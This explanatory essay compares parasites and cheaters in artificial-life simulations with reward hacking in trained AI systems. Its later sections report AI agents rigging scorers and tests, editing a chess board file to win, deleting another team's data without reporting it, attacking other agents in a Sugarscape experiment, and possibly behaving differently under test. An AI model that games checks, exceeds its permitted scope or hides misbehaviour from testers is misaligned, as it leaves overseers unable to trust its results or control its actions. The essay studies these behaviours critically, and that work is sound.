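### Spiral waves

Blocking access to other programs' code cannot protect replicators that need one another to reproduce. In Eigen's hypercycle, for example, each molecule helps the next one in a ring to replicate, and a parasite can break the ring when the molecules mix freely. In 1991 Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg studied what happens when molecules can help only their neighbours.

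*Spatio-temporal Dynamics in the Origin of Genetic Information* reports that hypercycles with five or more types formed rotating spirals, which resisted parasites. Each type grows best next to the type that helps it, so bands of different types follow one another around a centre and spread outwards. According to lecture slides from Utrecht University, the molecules at the core produce all the descendants in the long run.

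*Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* explains that a parasite in a spiral's arm may replicate faster than its competitors, but it moves outwards with the arm and decays at the outer edge. A parasite placed exactly in the middle kills the spiral. Neighbouring spirals then take over the space, and the parasite either dies or survives in an enclosed patch that the review compares to a cyst.

Selection therefore acts on whole spirals as well as on molecules. According to the slides, faster-rotating spirals take over the territory of slower ones, and selection can favour molecules that decay sooner. Decaying sooner would be a disadvantage in a well-mixed population.

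However, *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* reports that spirals do not form if the types of molecule differ too much from one another, and mutation keeps creating differences. The hypercycle was unstable when the molecules' properties could mutate. Hogeweg (2025), in the lecture slides *Eco-evolutionary dynamics*, also describes spirals as vulnerable to continuing mutation. Spirals protect better against a parasite introduced by an experimenter than against a steady supply of new mutants.

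### Less regular waves

Some other groups of replicators survived continuing mutation, probably because their wave patterns were less regular and so less easily disturbed. *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* describes waves with replicators at the front, spreading into empty space, and parasites at the back. The parasites outcompete the replicators at the back, run out of anything to copy them and die, which leaves empty space for another wave. In these simulations, replicators facing stronger parasites evolved to pair up with other molecules more often, even though pairing is how parasites get copied.

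This protection depends on slow movement. *Tag mechanism as a strategy for the RNA replicase to resist parasites* describes a model in which faster movement let a "super-parasite" reach every part of the grid. The replicators disappeared, and the parasites then died out because nothing was left to copy them.

Even with slow movement, parasites can destroy a population before waves have time to form. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) studied this using Stringmol, a simulation in which programs copy other programs that bind to them. In earlier, well-mixed versions, parasites had driven everything to extinction. On a grid, 12 of 20 populations still died out, but the other eight survived for all two million time steps.

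The surviving replicators evolved to work more slowly. Before copying its partner, a replicator overwrote itself with its own code, which left it unchanged unless it made an error. Suppose a replicator has 60 instructions, a parasite has 20, and copying takes one step per instruction. The parasite normally gets copied three times as fast as the replicator. If the replicator first spends 60 steps overwriting itself, copying another replicator takes 120 steps and copying the parasite takes 80, so the parasite gets copied only 1.5 times as fast.

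In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined most closely, replicators also evolved a check on their partners. A replicator handed control to its partner's code and began copying only if that code handed control back. Another replicator of the same type would hand control back, but the short parasites of the time lacked the instructions to do so.

New parasites soon got past the check. They were mutant replicators that could no longer copy but still had the instructions for returning control. The replicators evolved further checks, until only 323 of 5,671 reactions (about 6%) involved parasites. With parasites so rare, the checks mostly wasted time. Simpler replicators took over, and parasites became common again, much as Koonin and colleagues had argued they would.

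### Helping relatives and lookalikes

Stringmol's check relied on a signal, a cue that lets one organism tell others apart. Kinship or a shared marker can serve as a signal. If organisms help only those that give the right signal, cheaters may find it harder to benefit.

*Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) compared several signals in Avida. The researchers added instructions that let an organism give energy to one of its eight neighbours, which helped the neighbour run its program faster. Each donation took 5 units of energy from the giver and gave 50 to the recipient, and an organism could donate up to 100 times. The researchers ran each experiment 50 times, starting with 3,600 organisms that never donated.

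Selection worked against giving to neighbours at random. When organisms could give to their parents and offspring, they evolved to make nearly 100 donations each. But relatives do not always inherit the genes for giving, so the researchers added a stricter rule that allowed donations only between organisms whose 100-instruction programs differed by fewer than 15 changes. With both options available, organisms made about 90 donations under the stricter rule and fewer than ten under the kinship rule.

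A constraint can be too strict. *Suicidal selection* discusses Avida organisms that help their kin by killing themselves. A rule that counts too many organisms as kin can benefit cheaters that never make the sacrifice, while one that counts too few excludes mutants that have useful new traits or would make the same sacrifice themselves.

The most accurate signal should be a "green beard", a hypothetical example from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A green-beard gene gives its carriers a visible marker and makes them help others with the marker. In Clune's version, an organism qualified for help if it carried the green-beard instruction and had used it at least once. This rule lost to the one based on genetic similarity, which surprised the researchers.

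An organism qualified to receive donations after making just one. In a population where everyone else donated twice, an organism that donated once received just as much and saved 5 units. The researchers tested this explanation by requiring 25, 50 or 100 donations. Organisms evolved to make about the required number. When 100 were required, the green-beard strategy beat those based on kinship and similarity.

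Another version had no fixed requirement. Organisms gave only to those that donated exactly as often as they did, so one that made 99 donations no longer qualified for help from those that made 100. Giving rose almost to the maximum and stayed there for thousands of generations. Clune and colleagues doubted that such a gene exists in nature, because a single mutation would have to change the marker, the amount of help and the choice of recipient together.

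Kinship needs no such requirement, which the researchers explained with a thought experiment. A relative that gives less does well at first, but mainly at the expense of its own close kin. Once its descendants have replaced those kin, the descendants can get help only from one another, and more generous families overtake them.

Organisms in these experiments could not simply display a green beard without meeting the requirement, because Avida's software tested each newborn separately to see whether it made green-beard donations. Ofria, who also worked on this study, had seen organisms evolve to behave differently in such a test, but the paper reports nothing similar. The experiments are good evidence of what selection does when a marker is reliable, but they did not test whether a marker stays reliable if organisms can fake it.

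### Robots with misleading lights

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues let the meaning of a signal evolve in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007). They simulated colonies of ten robots in a square arena three metres across, with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could switch on a blue light, which the others could see and which used no energy.

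A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second at the poison. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place.

Each population had 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations from random genomes. The researchers varied whether a colony's members were genetically identical or unrelated. They also bred from either the best 200 individual robots or all the robots in the best 20 colonies. They ran each combination 20 times and compared it with colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

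| Colony members | Bred from | How robots used the light | Score compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Identical | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food | Lower |

In the first combination, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197. Yet none of these populations switched between the two systems in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have made communication fail.

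Among unrelated robots selected as individuals, the lights drew others away from the food. Robots in 17 of the 20 runs still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots lit up at random in the early generations. Because they gathered at the food, most of the light came from there, so approaching light helped robots find food. Robots that lit up elsewhere could then exploit this habit and face less competition at the food. Consistent with this explanation, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations.

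The researchers call these signals deceptive, but the word describes their effect on other robots and does not imply intention. Each robot's controller was a network with only 30 connections. Robots with the same lights and kind of controller evolved reliable signals when they were identical or when selection favoured whole colonies. When neither condition held, the colonies would have been better off without a signal.

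In a follow-up study, *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), robots with blue lights again searched an arena for food. They revealed the food's position by gathering there with their lights on, and selection soon favoured robots that concealed it.

The robots' concealment of food never became complete. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that by about generation 500, around 60% of robots never lit up near food, but around 10% lit up there most of the time. A third were strongly attracted to blue light and another third avoided it. Mitri and colleagues argue that concealment weakens the selection that produces it. As lights became a poorer guide to food, lighting up near it revealed less about where it was, and mutation could keep a mixture of habits in the population.

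### Running evolving code on a virtual computer

These measures would matter little to someone outside the simulation if its programs could escape. Ray considered this possibility when he designed Tierra, and gave three reasons for using a virtual computer, which exists only in software, instead of letting programs evolve in the machine code of a real one.

Ray considered safety the most urgent concern. Programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses or worms, and their changing code would make them hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs run only on its virtual computer. They are data to a real computer, and Ray thought them no more dangerous than the text in a word processor.

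Ray's other reasons for using a virtual computer were practical. A system written for a particular machine would become obsolete with it, but a virtual computer can be moved to new hardware. Real machine code might also be too fragile to support significant evolution. Ray noted that this fragility could make his first two concerns irrelevant, since such programs would not evolve into viruses.

Tierra's virtual computer limited what parasites and cheaters could affect, so Ray could let them evolve without first knowing what they would do. It did nothing to prevent them inside Tierra, and Ray did not want it to. The limit on what they could affect depends on the simulator's code. Sims's creatures exploited errors in their simulator's physics, and an error that let programs write outside the virtual computer's memory would be much more serious.

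### The cost of removing exploiters

Zaman and colleagues provide much better evidence than Ray's single comparison that parasites can preserve diversity. In the runs where parasites survived to the end, the most recent common ancestor of all the hosts had typically lived 3% of the way through the run, compared with 70% in runs without parasites. Parasites had kept separate families of hosts going almost from the start, while without them a single family usually took over much later.

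Hosts that evolved with parasites were also more able to change. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in their programs as in those of hosts that evolved without parasites. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up much less complex than those that kept their parasites, but more complex than those that never had any.

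Complex programs can also evolve without exploitation. In the earlier experiments by Lenski and colleagues, 23 of 50 Avida populations without parasites evolved EQU because the researchers rewarded the simpler functions that lead up to it. In the study with parasites, 17 populations evolved EQU, although the two studies used different conditions. An experimenter who can write suitable rewards may therefore lose little complexity by keeping exploiters out.

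Exploiters also don't always bring a benefit. The misleading lights made robots worse at feeding, and Stringmol's parasites wiped out more than half of its populations. Where the aim is diversity or complexity, Avida's approach seems safer than Tierra's open access. Avida keeps programs out of one another's code and lets researchers add parasites and choose how they infect hosts. These parasites can still die out, as they did in 12 of Zaman's 50 runs, nearly always after the hosts had evolved EQU or XOR (XOR needs four NAND operations).

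## What do these cases show about trained AI systems?

People who study the risks of AI cite these simulations to support two arguments. The first is that a badly chosen score will produce unwanted behaviour in a trained AI system, as it did in Sims's creatures. The second is that AI systems will evolve, and that evolution will make them selfish. Artificial life supports the first argument much better than the second.

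### How good are the anecdotes?

Many of the stories come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The people behind each chosen story became co-authors, including Ray, Sims, Krcah and Ofria.

First-hand accounts are more reliable than stories passed around at conferences, but these accounts don't show how often surprises happen, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. The 90 submissions would represent 9% of projects if they came from 1,000 projects, but less than 0.1% if they came from 100,000. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, but a sample chosen for being surprising can't establish that. The survey of researchers they suggest would be a better way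 to find out.

The collection could make unintended behaviour seem more or less common than it is. The organisers picked striking cases, but researchers leave failed runs out of their papers, so many other cases have probably gone unrecorded.

A recent collection about AI agents has the same weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints that users posted online, and describes them as "Reports, not verified events". The complaints can't be used to estimate a failure rate either, because users rarely post about an agent that did its job.

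Still, a few well-documented cases are enough to show that a high score doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, even when a competent researcher designed the scoring.

### Programs that passed tests without working

The cases in the collection that most resemble present-day AI involve software repair. GenProg fixes faulty programs by evolution. It randomly changes the code, runs tests written by a programmer, and breeds from the versions that pass the most tests.

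Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in each new version's output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with a file containing the correct answer. One version deleted the file, and it and its competitors then received perfect scores. A third test limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

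AI researchers call such results specification gaming, and Victoria Krakovna's list of examples puts evolved creatures and trained AI systems side by side.

Similar behaviour in trained AI systems is usually called reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "reward hacking" for cases where this leads a model to an unintended solution that earns a high reward. Lehman and colleagues drew the link to trained systems, and suggested using digital evolution to practise predicting what behaviour a score will encourage.

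Evolution copies some individuals more than others, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing a single model. A simplified case shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of a population that cheats, or the share of a model's attempts in which it cheats. Cheating earns an average score of *c* and honest work earns *h*. The odds of cheating are *p*/(1 − *p*), and their logarithm changes at these rates:

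selection: *s*(*c* − *h*)

training: *ap*(1 − *p*)(*c* − *h*)

The constants *s* and *a* set the speed. The second line describes a basic reinforcement learning method applied to a model with only two options, so real training is more complicated. But in both lines, cheating becomes more common whenever it scores higher than honest work.

Training and selection differ most when cheating is rare. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, training changes the odds of cheating only about 4% as fast as it would if the model cheated half the time. This is because training can reinforce only what the model tries, just as selection can spread only mutants that arise.

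Language models may try cheats sooner than evolution would, because they have learned from text about tests, files and cheating. GenProg, by contrast, deleted the answer file through random changes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an institute that has long warned of AI risk, describes agents that write the expected answers into their code or hack the tests, sometimes after reasoning explicitly about how to fool the grader. Evolved programs are a good comparison for this kind of failure, which does not require the AI system to copy itself.

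### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

The argument from selection among AI systems needs more assumptions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will produce AI agents that deceive people and gain power. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, summarises the argument as starting from three conditions for natural selection: AI systems vary, newer models descend from older ones, and the best stay on the market while the rest are discarded. Hendrycks adds that selection usually favours selfish species over those altruistic towards other species.

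*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. An AI that puts many people out of work is selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of a person. Competition may well favour such systems, but that alone gives little reason to expect them to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

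Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. In the academic version of *The Selfish Machine*, they compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can choose docile animals. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that deception evolves in nature because it helps the deceiver's genes spread, whereas deceiving a user does not get a language model copied more. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, and that whole systems do not have to survive.

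This is a good reply to the claim about selfishness. Tierra's parasites spread because they reproduced by running a neighbour's code, whereas a model does not reproduce by faking a test result. The reply is less reassuring about deception, because if training rewards misleading answers, a model will give more of them whether or not it has anything to gain. Boudry does not regard this as deception in the full sense, but he concedes that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

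People could also reward deception through their choice of which systems to build on. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their successors, while humans decide which lines get computing power. In this model, deception spreads if it raises a system's fitness above the level its usefulness alone would produce. For example, people will pick a version that deserves a rating of 8 over one that deserves 10 if the worse version gains 3 points by exaggerating its results.

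Objective criteria reduce this risk in the model, but they may not always be enough. In Avida, Ofria's measure of replication speed was objective, yet organisms evaded it by replicating more slowly where he measured them.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. The falling towers in Sims's simulation, a breeder scenario, show what can go wrong when people control reproduction, but the towers gained nothing at other creatures' expense. Parasites evolved in Tierra, an ecosystem scenario where programs reproduced on their own.

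According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, the three researchers want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the danger was.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can fail, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. This is a serious problem for widely used systems. If a model fails once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure, but a billion uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

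They also point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". An exact copy of a model has the same parameters as the original, so selection has no inherited differences to act on unless something changes the copy's parameters.

Random errors changed the programs in Tierra, whereas AI systems might change themselves deliberately. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares the two processes in a mathematical model and finds that a population adapts faster when its members can generate and select their own improvements, if they learn well enough. Such a population would also adapt faster to a mistaken objective.

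Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so they disagree mainly about timing. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for a measurable way to decide when an AI deployment has become capable of evolving, which would help settle their disagreement.

Boudry is somewhat reassured that parasites in nature almost never kill off their host populations. But parasites in the Stringmol simulation often wiped out whole populations, though its replicators were unusually vulnerable because they depended on one another for copying.

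### How often do AI agents cheat?

Sims's twitching swimmers exploited errors in the software that simulated their world. AI agents can similarly interfere with the software around a task. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to beat a chess program that was too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the game in 88% of runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36%.

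Those are older models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on tasks it describes as ordinary. The test has 25 scenarios, and each model repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

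| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Unlike the anecdotes, these figures include the runs in which nothing went wrong. They depend on the scenarios Gray Swan wrote, so they do not measure how often models cheat in everyday use. But the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, which suggests that training models on scores does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

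A major difference between AI agents and virtual creatures is that agents can be given instructions. Sims could not tell his simulated swimmers to obey the laws of physics, while an AI agent can read a rule and still break it. The UK's AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules prohibited. All five models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the institute asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

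Explicit rules help reduce cheating, but they can also redirect it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. The remaining cheats shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. Similarly, Krcah's new jumping score eliminated motionless towers but rewarded somersaulting poles.

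Closing the gaps in the software can work better, as it did for Sims. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without making the models less successful. However, some models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder ones.

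Cheating may also spread from one kind of task to another within a single model. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Sims's swimmers had no other tasks to cheat on, so studying evolved creatures like them would not reveal this problem.

### Do language models play dead?

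A model could also get a low cheating score by recognising that it was being tested. Avida's organisms did something similar when they stopped copying themselves after reading the numbers Ofria used in his tests.

Some language models write that they think they are being tested. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes an experiment in which four models had to write sorting code under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and prohibitions. When the task was impossible, they often rigged the evaluation, even if the instructions forbade it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote that it was in an evaluation, and the researchers compared how often it cheated in those cases with how often it cheated when it wrote that the situation was real. MIRI also cites a March 2026 report by Anthropic on evaluation awareness in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

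The comparison of cheating rates is important because the organisms in Avida not only recognised the test but also hid the behaviour it was meant to catch. A model that writes "this is a test" and then cheats has not hidden its cheating. Written remarks are also uncertain evidence of recognition, since a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention one by mistake.

Even so, testing can favour models that behave well only under test. A developer might have 100 candidate models, of which 80 behave well, 15 misbehave everywhere, and five misbehave only when they detect no sign of a test. If the developer tests them all and discards the 15, the share that would misbehave in use falls from 20% to about 6%. The test is therefore well worth running, but it cannot detect the five that remain.

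In Avida, the five would also have reproduced faster than the other 80 and taken over the population. A developer's candidates do not reproduce, so the five remain 6% of the total unless the developer keeps retraining and testing in a way that favours them. Ofria eventually solved his problem by measuring organisms in the population, and the equivalent for AI would be to monitor models in real use.

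### Language models in a world like Polyworld

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a version of Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and eating provided 50. An agent could also share energy, spend 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but gave no goal.

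When food was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially. In another experiment, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In some runs, they added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Attack rate, standard prompt | Attack rate, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
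| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's text describes the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash the other way round.)

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that language models pick up something like a survival instinct from human writing, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. They do not state the number of trials, but they appear to have run six per condition, because every rate is a multiple of one-sixth and the averages and spreads they report for sharing also fit that number. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and in one of six with the other. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time.

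The prompt also included the option to "attack and kill" others for energy, so the agents did not have to discover predation. Milder wording gave similar results in preliminary runs, but it still included attack as an option. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its aggression outside the game reflected a real instinct. It seems at least as likely that the model was continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested.

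The models also did not consistently put their own survival first. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials with the standard prompt. In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone. Four models obeyed only a third of the time, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did.

Masumori and Ikegami's agents did reproduce, unlike those in the cheating tests. But the paper describes no inherited variation between parents and offspring, so an aggressive agent could not pass on its aggression. Polyworld's creatures evolved their habits over generations in the simulation, whereas any tendency to attack in these agents came from the prompt and the training of the underlying models.

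### Cheats that spread between agents

AI agents can also copy one another's methods. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

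Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again on a different problem with an empty record. 70% of them did so, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This is closer to an invasion than anything in the Sugarscape study, although the cheat spreads without any change to the models. Agents were also more likely to copy an accepted cheat than a rejected one, so a cheat's success affected how far it spread. The cheats could evolve if agents altered them while copying and the better versions spread further, but Vaid's results do not establish that this happens.

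Labelling a cheat as rejected gave little protection, because most agents copied it anyway. Tierra had a similar weakness, since parasites could probably still run the code of dead organisms. Deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record may therefore be safer than labelling it.
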